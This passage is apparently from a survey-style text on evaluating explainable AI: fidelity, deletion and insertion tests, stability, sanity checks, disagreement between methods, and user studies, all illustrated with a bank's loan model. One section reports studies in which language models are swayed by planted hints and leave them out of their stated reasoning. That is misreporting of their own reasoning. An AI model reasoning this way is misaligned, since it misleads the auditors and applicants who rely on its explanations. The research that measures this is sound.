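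Nauta and colleagues recommend choosing several measures that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. They accept that no method will do well on all twelve, since complete explanations are rarely compact. Later authors have selected properties from this list. *EXCODER* (2026), for example, tests explanations of time-series classifiers for correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence.

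### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates. If f is the model, g the surrogate and n the number of cases:

Fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

The bank's model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 100. The researcher compares two rules that might explain it.

| Rule | Approvals matched | Refusals matched | Fidelity |
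|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Refuse anyone above a certain debt ratio | 860 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 93% |

The first rule explains none of the refusals, yet it scores only three points less than the second, which matches most of them. Although the second rule scores 93%, the model approved 40 of the 110 people that rule refuses.

Fidelity weights every case equally, as if people cared equally about every decision. At the bank, most of the people who want an explanation are among the 100. The researcher should therefore report the two groups separately or average their shares, which gives 50% for the first rule and about 83% for the second.

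Another shortcut is to compare how accurately the surrogate and the model each predict repayment. Nauta and colleagues point out that two models with similar accuracy can make their mistakes on different cases, so comparing their outputs directly is more informative.

Even perfect fidelity would not show that the surrogate is faithful, because the surrogate could compute the same outputs in a different way. For this reason, Nauta and colleagues classify fidelity under completeness and object that some authors present it as a test of correctness. They cite a proof by Anders and colleagues that, for any classifier, it is possible to build another with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily different explanations.

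The problem also arises when no one is trying to deceive. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different kinds of model that make the same predictions and finds that SHAP can still give them different attributions. One reason this can happen is that SHAP tests a model on invented combinations of inputs, where two models may disagree even if they agree in every real case.

### Deletion and insertion

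A feature attribution does not predict outputs, so researchers can check it by changing the model's inputs. The deletion test replaces the inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should change quickly. The insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores the originals in the same order.

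Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests for images. They plot the model's probability for its original answer against the share of pixels removed or restored, and measure the area under the curve. With only a few inputs, the average height of the curve is a simple equivalent. If d is the number of inputs and f is the probability the model gives to the output under explanation:

Deletion = average of f(x with its top k inputs replaced), for k = 0, 1, …, d

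Insertion = average of f(x with all but its top k inputs replaced), for k = 0, 1, …, d

A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Suppose the model gives our applicant a 0.80 probability of refusal, and the researcher replaces each input with the value of a typical approved applicant.

| Order of replacement | None | One | Two | Three | All four | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
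| Debt ratio, years in job, missed payments, income | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Income, missed payments, years in job, debt ratio | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The explanation that ranks the debt ratio first does better. Its insertion score is 0.59, because restoring inputs in one order produces the same combinations as replacing them in the reverse order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single score, which would be 0.27 here.

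Readers have to check whether a high or low score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measures how often the model's answer changes, rather than the probability of its original answer, so a high deletion score and a low insertion score are better. The word "fidelity" can also mislead, since some authors use it for deletion and insertion tests.

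Both tests assume that people want to know which inputs the output is most sensitive to, but an applicant may care more about which inputs they can change. The tests also use only the order of the inputs, so an explanation could exaggerate the top input's share without lowering its score.

A measure called infidelity checks the numbers themselves. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the average squared difference between the change that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs. A version for replaced inputs is:

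Infidelity = average of (sum of the replaced inputs' attributions − actual change in f)²

Suppose the explanation assigns a score of 0.48 to the debt ratio and 0.13 to years in job. It predicts that replacing the debt ratio will lower the refusal probability by 0.48, and the actual fall is 0.45. It predicts a fall of 0.61 if both inputs are replaced, and the actual fall is 0.60. These errors are small, so the infidelity is low.

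#### The choice of replacement values

All these tests depend on what the researcher replaces the original input with. Petsiuk and colleagues already knew that the replacement could introduce false evidence. For instance, if they restored an oval patch of an image onto a plain background, the model might classify the patch as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred background for the insertion test and a constant colour for the deletion test.

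Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that the methods' ranking under deletion changed greatly with the replacement value. They also proved that the problem arises in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results.

How a test changes the inputs can affect which explanation it favours. Suppose a linear credit score adds 10 points of risk for each missed payment and 1 point for each percentage point of debt ratio. An applicant has one missed payment and a debt ratio of 45%. Replacing an input with zero changes the score by the input's weight times its value, which is 10 for missed payments and 45 for the debt ratio, so this test favours explanations that put the debt ratio first. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to an input changes the score by half the input's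 weight on average. That is 5 for missed payments and 0.5 for the debt ratio, so explanations that put missed payments first do better.

Picard and colleagues got more stable rankings with insertion, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any the model had seen in training, so an explanation could score well by quickly making the image look normal, even if it had not found what the model relied on.

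The two tests also favour different kinds of explanation. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), explanations that pick out a few regions sharply do better on deletion, while those that spread importance more widely do better on insertion. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also found that insertion favours broad maps. In that paper, the method with the best deletion results was the least stable, so a researcher could change which method ranks first by choosing a different measure.

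ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids testing a model on data unlike what it was trained on by removing the top-ranked inputs from all the training data and training a new model. If the explanation was right, the new model should lose much more accuracy than one trained without randomly chosen inputs. But Nauta and colleagues object that ROAR tests the explanation against a different model from the one it was meant to explain. For example, if income and debt ratio carried much the same information, a loan model retrained without income could use debt ratio instead and lose little accuracy, even if the original model relied on income.

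The bank's researcher can keep the original model, take replacement values from real applicants, and check that the resulting combinations are plausible. They should also repeat the test with a second kind of replacement and include a random ranking for comparison. If a different explanation scores better with the second kind of replacement, the researcher cannot tell from the test which explanation is more faithful.

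### Size and sparsity

Size is the number of parts in an explanation, such as rules, conditions or inputs. For a feature attribution, sparsity is the share of inputs it leaves out:

Sparsity = 1 − (number of inputs with a non-zero attribution) / d

Attribution methods often give every input a nonzero value, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. If the applicant's attributions are 0.48, 0.13, 0.06 and 0.03, a cut-off of 0.05 leaves three inputs and a sparsity of 25%. A cut-off of 0.10 leaves two inputs and a sparsity of 50%, although the model and the explanation method are the same.

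The usual reason for preferring small explanations is that people can hold only so much in mind, but experiments are needed to test whether short explanations help them. Counting parts also assumes that every part is equally easy to understand. A single condition on "debt-to-income ratio" might take an applicant longer to understand than two conditions on missed payments and years in a job.

The size of an explanation is meaningless without a measure of what the explanation covers. The rule "approve everyone" is as compact as a rule can be because it has no conditions, but it cannot account for any rejections.

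Researchers can measure a counterfactual explanation by how many inputs it changes or by how much it changes them. Lowering the debt ratio from 0.45 to 0.38 and staying two more years in the job each change one input, but comparing the sizes of these changes requires deciding how many years equal 0.07 of a debt ratio. Nauta and colleagues describe a related measure, pragmatism, which gives each change a penalty based on its difficulty. The penalty can be infinite, for example if the explanation suggests that the applicant become younger.

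### Stability

Stability measures whether an explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly. Sarpong and Commey give the formula for max-sensitivity, where φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x:

Max-sensitivity = largest value of ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ for any y within distance r of x

The double bars mean the distance between the two lists, and a lower result means a more stable explanation. Suppose a second applicant differs from the first only in debt ratio, which is 0.46. The attribution for debt ratio falls from 0.48 to 0.28, and the one for years in job rises from 0.13 to 0.33, so two nearly identical applicants would learn that different things mattered most. The distance is √(0.20² + 0.20²), or about 0.28.

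The measure assumes that people expect similar cases to have similar explanations, and that the chosen distance matches their idea of "similar". The first assumption is reasonable when the model treats the cases alike, but if it applies an extra penalty above 0.455, the explanation should change. Nauta and colleagues cite a recommendation to check that the model's output stays the same before comparing explanations. The bank could also get perfect stability by giving everyone the same attributions.

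An explanation may be unstable because of the model, the explanation method or both. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which the most repeatable method for one network performed differently on another. A bank that replaces its model therefore can't assume its old stability results still hold.

### Randomisation checks

Saliency maps explain an image classifier's output by highlighting the pixels that supposedly mattered to it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested these maps in two ways and found that some popular types hardly depended on the classifier.

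The first check replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. The second check shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

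Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same as the network's weights were randomised. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. A person might find such a map convincing because it outlines the bird in a picture, but it would also outline the bird if the network's weights were random. Simple gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both checks, as did GradCAM.

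Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With a method called integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after they had randomised several layers. Visual inspection would have missed an almost immediate change in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

The bank could do the second check by shuffling the repayment records in its training data and retraining the model. If the explanation for our applicant still put the same weight on the debt ratio, it would not show how debt relates to repayment.

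*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original checks, passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The original failures may therefore partly reflect images in which one object stood out for any network, trained or not.

Passing these checks is also weak evidence. A map of newly generated random noise would pass because it changes every time. Nauta and colleagues treat the checks as necessary but insufficient, as do Sarpong and Commey. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats a pass as suggesting that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is more than the check can show. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses a pass better, reporting it alongside deletion and insertion results.

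### Disagreement between attribution methods

If several methods give the same explanation, a researcher may feel more confident in it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and found that 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

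The interviewees did not expect the methods' numbers to match, since the methods calculate different quantities. They cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and in which direction each one pushed. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest compares the k most important inputs in two explanations:

Feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

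Suppose one method ranks debt ratio and years in job highest for our applicant, and another ranks debt ratio and missed payments highest. Their feature agreement is 1/2. Two random pairs from four inputs would also score 1/2 on average, so the figure needs a comparison with chance.

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Feature agreement, the share of top-ranked inputs that two methods have in common, was somewhat higher. But they compared the top five of only seven inputs, so even random lists would share about 71% of their entries on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs each.

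For images, the similarity between methods' results depended heavily on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked the importance of image regions similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two other methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses about resolving the conflict, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

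Work from 2026 suggests that many of these conflicts arise because researchers are using the methods to answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between methods tells us about the model only when the methods define a missing input the same way and share settings such as the comparison values. For example, one explanation might compare our applicant with the average applicant, and another with the average approved applicant. Missed payments could matter in the second comparison but not the first, and both explanations could be right.

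A single method can also produce different attributions when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, examines how attributions change with the values used to replace parts of the input. It also warns that methods can agree and still be wrong. Nauta and colleagues class agreement between methods as a measure of coherence rather than correctness.

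*GRANITE* (2026) tries to find groups of cases for which explanation methods agree. At the bank, they might agree about applicants with very high debts and disagree about the rest. A researcher could then use the simple explanation for the first group and investigate the second, starting with whether the inputs are correlated. *GRANITE* shows that correlated inputs can cause disagreement even when the model only adds their effects.

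### Testing the reasoning that a language model writes

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text does not include an importance score for each part of the input, so researchers cannot run a deletion test on it directly. Instead, they often add a cue to the input and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Suppose the bank asks a language model to assess an application, and the model approves it. The researcher adds the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal" and runs the model again. If the answer changes to a refusal, the sentence probably caused the change. Reasoning that cites only the debt ratio has then left out a factor that decided the outcome. The usual score is:

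Acknowledgement rate = (cases where the cue changed the answer and the reasoning mentions it) / (cases where the cue changed the answer)

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from two standard benchmarks, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. The study used six kinds of hint, including an answer the user favoured and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs.

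The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, it was 53.9% for hints about which answer the user favoured and 35.5% for what Young calls consistency hints. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did.

How often models appear to mention a hint depends partly on how researchers identify mentions. Young searched for telltale phrases, then used a panel of three language models. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, but a difference of a few points between two models is hard to interpret unless the same classifier scored both.

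The result also depends on which text the researcher reads, because many of these models write a long working-out and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the working-out mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In 0.5%, only the answer mentioned it, and in 11.8%, neither did. A bank that showed applicants only the final answer would therefore remove most of the evidence. However, these figures come from keyword searches, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it changed the answer.

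Planting a cue tests only whether the reasoning omits one known influence. A model could mention the branch manager and still misreport how it used the applicant's income. The rate at which a model acknowledges one type of cue also may not hold for another. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Developers can train models to do better on this test. *CRoS* (2026) presents a training method that makes models mention the hint in their reasoning more often. In one example, the model calculates the correct answer, notes that the metadata suggests a different one, and then gives the wrong answer from the metadata. Training can therefore make the reasoning more faithful without stopping the hint from misleading the model.

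Another test alters the model's reasoning instead of its input. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, it probably did not depend on the altered steps. How much answers depended on the reasoning varied considerably by task.

### Whether stated reasoning counts as an explanation

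*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) lists chain-of-thought reasoning among post-hoc explanations, alongside feature attributions and counterfactuals. The paper holds that an explanation presented as reflecting a model must be verifiably consistent with that model, or with the particular behaviour it describes. Reasoning that leaves out a hint that determined the model's answer fails this requirement. The paper adds that faithfulness is not enough, because a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be useful.

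The "post-hoc" label is an imperfect fit for a model's written reasoning. A model usually writes its reasoning before the answer and produces each new word partly from the preceding words, so the reasoning can be one of the causes of the answer, whereas a SHAP value cannot because it is calculated afterwards. Lanham and colleagues' results support this argument for tasks where changing the reasoning changes the answer. In other tasks, the reasoning could contribute little to the answer.

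Zhong treats explanation as giving meaning to someone else, which separates the question of whether a text is an explanation from whether it gives the actual causes. An explanation includes causal claims only "when those claims are warranted". By this definition, a model's stated reasoning can be an explanation if it is written for someone to understand, but nobody should treat it as a causal account without further evidence. The drawback is that applicants who read "We refused your application because of your debt ratio" are unlikely to make this distinction.

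Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's reasoning may help people monitor the model even if it does not mirror the underlying computation. An auditor who finds the branch manager's opinion in the reasoning has a good lead to investigate, but the opinion may have decided the case even if it doesn't appear there.

The bank could therefore keep the text for its auditors and describe it as the model's stated reasoning. Before telling an applicant that they were refused because of their debt ratio, it should change only the ratio and see whether the decision changes.

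## Measuring whether people understand

A letter can describe the bank's model accurately without teaching the applicant anything about it. Researchers can measure understanding by giving people a task that requires it or by asking them how well they understand. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to raise people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on their test results.

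### Ways to measure understanding

| Measure | A question about the loan model | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the model approve this applicant? | Whether people can predict decisions | Common sense may be enough to guess the answer |
| Counterfactual simulation | The model refused this applicant. Would it approve them after two more years in the job? | Whether people know what the output depends on | The result depends on which changes the researcher picks |
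| Error detection | Is the model wrong about this applicant? | Whether people know the model's limits | A lending expert may spot the error without understanding the model |
| Description | How does the model reach its decisions? | People's picture of the whole model | Articulate people score better |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 5? | The feeling of understanding | The feeling may be wrong |

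In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, people work out how to change an input so that the model gives a different output. Later researchers usually change the input themselves and ask people to predict the model's output, which is easier to score.

Whether an explanation appears to help people understand a model can depend on the task used to test them. Rong and colleagues cite a study by Arora and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to forward simulation, but some helped people edit an input to change the output. Rong and colleagues also repeat Lipton's warning that forward simulation suits only models simple enough for a person to grasp. For a complex model, researchers can ask participants narrower questions, such as which inputs it uses or whether a higher income makes approval more likely.

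Descriptions can reveal misconceptions that a prediction test would miss. The researcher could list true statements about the loan model, count how many of them each participant mentions, and count the false claims separately. How much a participant should know depends on their purpose. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly compare a driver, who knows how to operate a car, with a mechanic, who knows how its parts work. An applicant who wants to reapply needs the driver's kind of knowledge.

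### A test with 40 loan decisions

Suppose the researcher recruits three groups. All three study the same examples of the model's decisions, but the first sees no explanations, the second sees explanation A with each example, and the third sees explanation B. Everyone then predicts the model's decisions on 40 new applications without seeing any explanations.

As with fidelity, someone who always answered "approved" would score about 90% on a typical sample, so the researcher chooses the 40 applicants to include 20 approvals and 20 refusals. In each group, the researcher includes 10 applicants the model was right about and 10 it was wrong about. Someone who knows exactly who will repay, but nothing about the model, would then predict only 20 of the 40 decisions correctly.

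To balance the cases in this way, the researcher has to know who repaid. Stumpf and colleagues point out that a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. The researcher could avoid this problem by using loans the bank made before it introduced the model.

| Group | Average correct out of 40 | Accuracy | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 24 | 60% | 3.0 |
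| Explanation A | 30 | 75% | 3.2 |
| Explanation B | 24 | 60% | 4.1 |

The gain from explanation A is:

30/40 − 24/40 = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

Guessing would give 20 correct answers on average, so the group without explanations scored only 4 above chance, while the group with explanation A scored 10 above it. The researcher needs many participants to show that these results aren't due to luck, because a single person guessing would get 24 or more right about 13% of the time. More cases would help too, since explanation A might work better on these 40 than on others.

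Explanation B made people feel that they understood the model better but didn't help them predict what it would do, so a researcher who used only the questionnaire would have recommended B.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose the researcher had tested people on the same applications that the explanations described. Anyone who read that the model gave an applicant an 80% probability of refusal could answer "refused", and could get all 40 right this way without knowing how the model treats debt. Deleting the probability might not be enough, because a list of inputs that all count against the applicant also reveals the outcome.

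Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found this flaw in Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal, in which people see an input with its explanation and predict the output for that same input. Three earlier studies had also used the same cases for explaining and testing. Researchers can avoid the flaw by explaining some cases and testing people on others, as in the loan example.

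Counterfactual tests can have the same problem. If the letter gives a debt ratio of 0.38, asking the applicant what the model would do at that ratio tests only whether they read the letter. The researcher could instead ask about a ratio of 0.42 combined with one fewer missed payment, but the letter may not contain enough information to answer that.

### Hase and Bansal's simulation tests

Hase and Bansal were the first to combine separate test cases, a baseline without explanations, balanced data and compulsory answers. They tested 32 undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions. All the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

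In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without an explanation of its output for the original input and then with one.

LIME, one of the five explanation methods, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. A method that compares an input with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, from about 63%. No other improvement was statistically significant. One method combined the other four, and students rated its explanations among the best, but it raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

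Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, and at their threshold about one in 20 would look significant by chance if no explanation helped. The same students took the test twice, and no group repeated it without explanations, so practice could account for part of a gain. Testing separate groups, as in the loan example, avoids this problem. Because the margins of error were wide, some methods that seemed to fail may have helped a little.

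### Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments on transparent models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version published 2021) tested whether people understand a model better when they can see inside it. In four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups worked with a model that used either two inputs or eight, and they saw either its formula or only its predictions. A fifth group had no model. The predictions for ordinary apartments were the same in all four versions, so any difference between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

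People who saw the formula with two inputs guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the formula with eight inputs did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. The eight-input formula gave people all the information they needed to calculate the answer, but probably more than they could use.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predictions were much too high. For a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's formula corrected its prediction less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

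The two-input formula therefore helped people on one measure of understanding and hurt them on another. The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted them. In the third, participants had to estimate prices before they saw the model, and those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between the groups.

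However, this measure doesn't isolate understanding. The researchers inferred error detection from how far people's estimates departed from the model's, but someone could notice the extra bathrooms and still stay close to the model's figure. Asking participants "Is this prediction too high, and why?" would separate noticing a mistake from acting on it.

### Questionnaires

The simplest questionnaires contain one or two statements. Stumpf and colleagues give examples in which people rate whether they understand how a model makes its predictions and whether they could predict its behaviour. The second statement is useful because a researcher can check it with a simulation test.

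Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed a longer questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in 2018 and published it again in *Measures for Explainable AI* (2023). People rate their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. Paraphrased for the bank, these include:

- The explanation helps me understand how the loan model works.
- It has enough detail.
- It seems complete.
- It is useful for what I want to do.

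Only the first of these is about understanding the model. An applicant could agree that a letter is detailed and useful but misunderstand what it says about debt. The scale can measure satisfaction, which may matter in itself, but it can't replace a test of understanding.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020) proposed the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. They use "causability" for how far an explanation gives a person causal understanding, and they developed the scale with medicine in mind. It has ten statements, also rated from 1 to 5. Paraphrased, a loan officer would rate whether:

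- the information covered the relevant causes in enough detail;
- the explanations helped the officer understand cause and effect;
- the officer could understand them without help;
- the officer could adjust the level of detail;
- the explanations arrived quickly enough.

The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. Only two of the ten statements mention causes, so an officer who gave those two the lowest rating and the other eight the highest would still score (2 × 1 + 8 × 5)/50 = 0.84, which looks like a good result for causal understanding. The researcher should therefore report the answers to each statement as well as the total.

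Many researchers write their own questions rather than reuse existing ones. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviewed 73 user studies, only 19 of which shared an evaluation framework with another study in the sample. In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) found a similar lack of standardisation and validation in 65 studies and called for validated questionnaires. Shared questions would make results easier to compare, but people could still misjudge their own understanding.

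### Why felt and tested understanding diverge

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions. The volunteers saw its answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They made each prediction first without GPT-4's written explanation of its original answer, and then with it.

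With the explanations, the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, although according to the paper's abstract, explanations consistently improved accuracy for both people and language models. The volunteers' accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up question supplied extra context, but fell by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up.

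The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that people could apply to the new question. They misled people when they contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred from this that the model would call police work dangerous. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one for reasons like this.

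People may also be rating something other than their understanding of the model. An applicant who follows every sentence of a letter may say they understand the model when they understand only the letter. People who like an explanation may be more likely to call it understandable, which would fit the finding that satisfaction and understandability ratings matched closely in the study of fake reviews.

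Another cause is the illusion of explanatory depth: people tend to think they understand complicated things better than they do. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding of a model lower after they had to apply that understanding. The order of the self-rating and the test therefore matters, because a rating given after the test will partly reflect how hard people found the questions.

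People can also understand a model better without feeling that they do. In a study by Cheng and colleagues that the same review describes, seeing inside a model improved people's test results but did not significantly change how well they thought they understood it. This may be because people who learn how a model works also learn how complicated it is.

Some of the apparent gap may be measurement error. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher made better predictions from it. But on the film reviews, their estimate of the change in accuracy for a one-point higher rating ranged from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.2, so they could not rule out a modest link. Short tests measure understanding imprecisely, which makes any real link harder to detect.

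Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of understanding and comparing them. In the loan study, participants could state their confidence in each of the 40 predictions. If they were right only 60% of the time when they said they were certain, the explanation would have made them overconfident. That could do more harm than leaving them unsure, because a person who knows they don't understand a refusal can ask for help. Volunteers can't fully represent real applicants, since people who have just been refused a loan may be too upset to take much in.

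### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Testing people is expensive, so some researchers give the same tests to a language model instead. *ConSim* (2025) does this to evaluate explanations built from recognisable concepts. It presents testing a language model as an approximation that can justify later studies with people, not as a replacement for them. It cites work by De Bona and colleagues in which a language model tended to reach the same conclusions as human participants, but that work covered only one user study.

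Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, provide the broadest evidence in favour. They adapted five published user studies, gave them to 14 language models, and checked only whether each model ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, and every model's overall correlation was positive.

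They argue that a stand-in for people can get the scores wrong but the order right, just as a badly calibrated thermometer can still show which of two days was hotter. Suppose people score 30 with explanation A and 24 with B, while a language model scores 38 and 33. The model's errors of 8 and 9 are nearly equal, so A still scores higher. If the model scored 36 and 37, its errors would be 6 and 13. They would differ by 7, more than the real gap of 6, so B would score higher. But the researcher can't know how much the errors differ without testing people.

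The figure of 0.65 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three things have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the right one. The best evidence comes from a study of how well explanations teach people to make predictions. Eight of the 14 language models matched the human order exactly, which a random ordering would do about one time in six. But the models and the people took different tests, because the models had probably already learned the formula for the original subject, blood alcohol levels, and Kenny and colleagues had to replace it with invented data.

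*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the experiments in *ConSim*, which had the same lead author, and found a more basic problem. On several datasets, language models standing in for people predicted another model's outputs with more than 70% accuracy when they saw only the task and the names of the possible answers. The other model had got half of the cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, the stand-ins had to match at least 40% of the other model's mistakes without seeing any explanation. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little.

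*ConSim* replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 1" to try to prevent this. Poché and colleagues then tested a useless explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real explanation of its kind. This is the same flaw as letting people read the answer in the explanation, and it remained even though the labels were meant to make the language model rely on the explanations.

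Hong and Roth compared a language model with people directly. It gave the same yes/no prediction as their volunteers only about 60% of the time, when chance would produce about 50%. Explanations also raised the language models' accuracy by about 15 to 30 percentage points on average, compared with two points for people. The language models answered a wider set of questions, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but a researcher who used the models in place of people would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped.

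Research on other subjects gives similar reasons for caution. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes work by Aher and colleagues in which simulated participants reproduced classic experiments but showed a "hyper-accuracy distortion", meaning they were right more often than real people would be. This is a serious drawback in a test of understanding, where the researcher needs to know what confuses people. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's responses. They treat this as a case study of the difficulties and do not draw conclusions about simulated participants in general.

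Stand-ins are more useful for preparing a study than for replacing its participants. *UnexpectedParrots* proposes reading a language model's reasoning to check whether simulated people from different groups interpret a question as intended. The bank's researcher could use a language model to find ambiguous questions, or to rank ten very different explanations and keep the top three. Before trusting the ranking, the researcher should also run the test with no explanation and with one that only gives away the answer. If the model already gets 28 of the 40 right without help, or if the giveaway ranks first, the researcher can learn little about the explanations from the ranking. Even if the model passes both checks, the researcher still has to test the final three explanations on people to find out whether applicants understand their refusals.

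## Measuring trust and reliance

A loan officer who understands the bank's model still has to decide whether to follow its recommendation on each application. Researchers often treat this as a question of trust, and many expect explanations to increase that trust.

### Why researchers expect explanations to raise trust

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of research on AI ethics, found that papers mentioned trust most often in connection with transparency and explainability. Many assumed that these properties would "build trust", but the evidence was unclear about when they do so and for whom.

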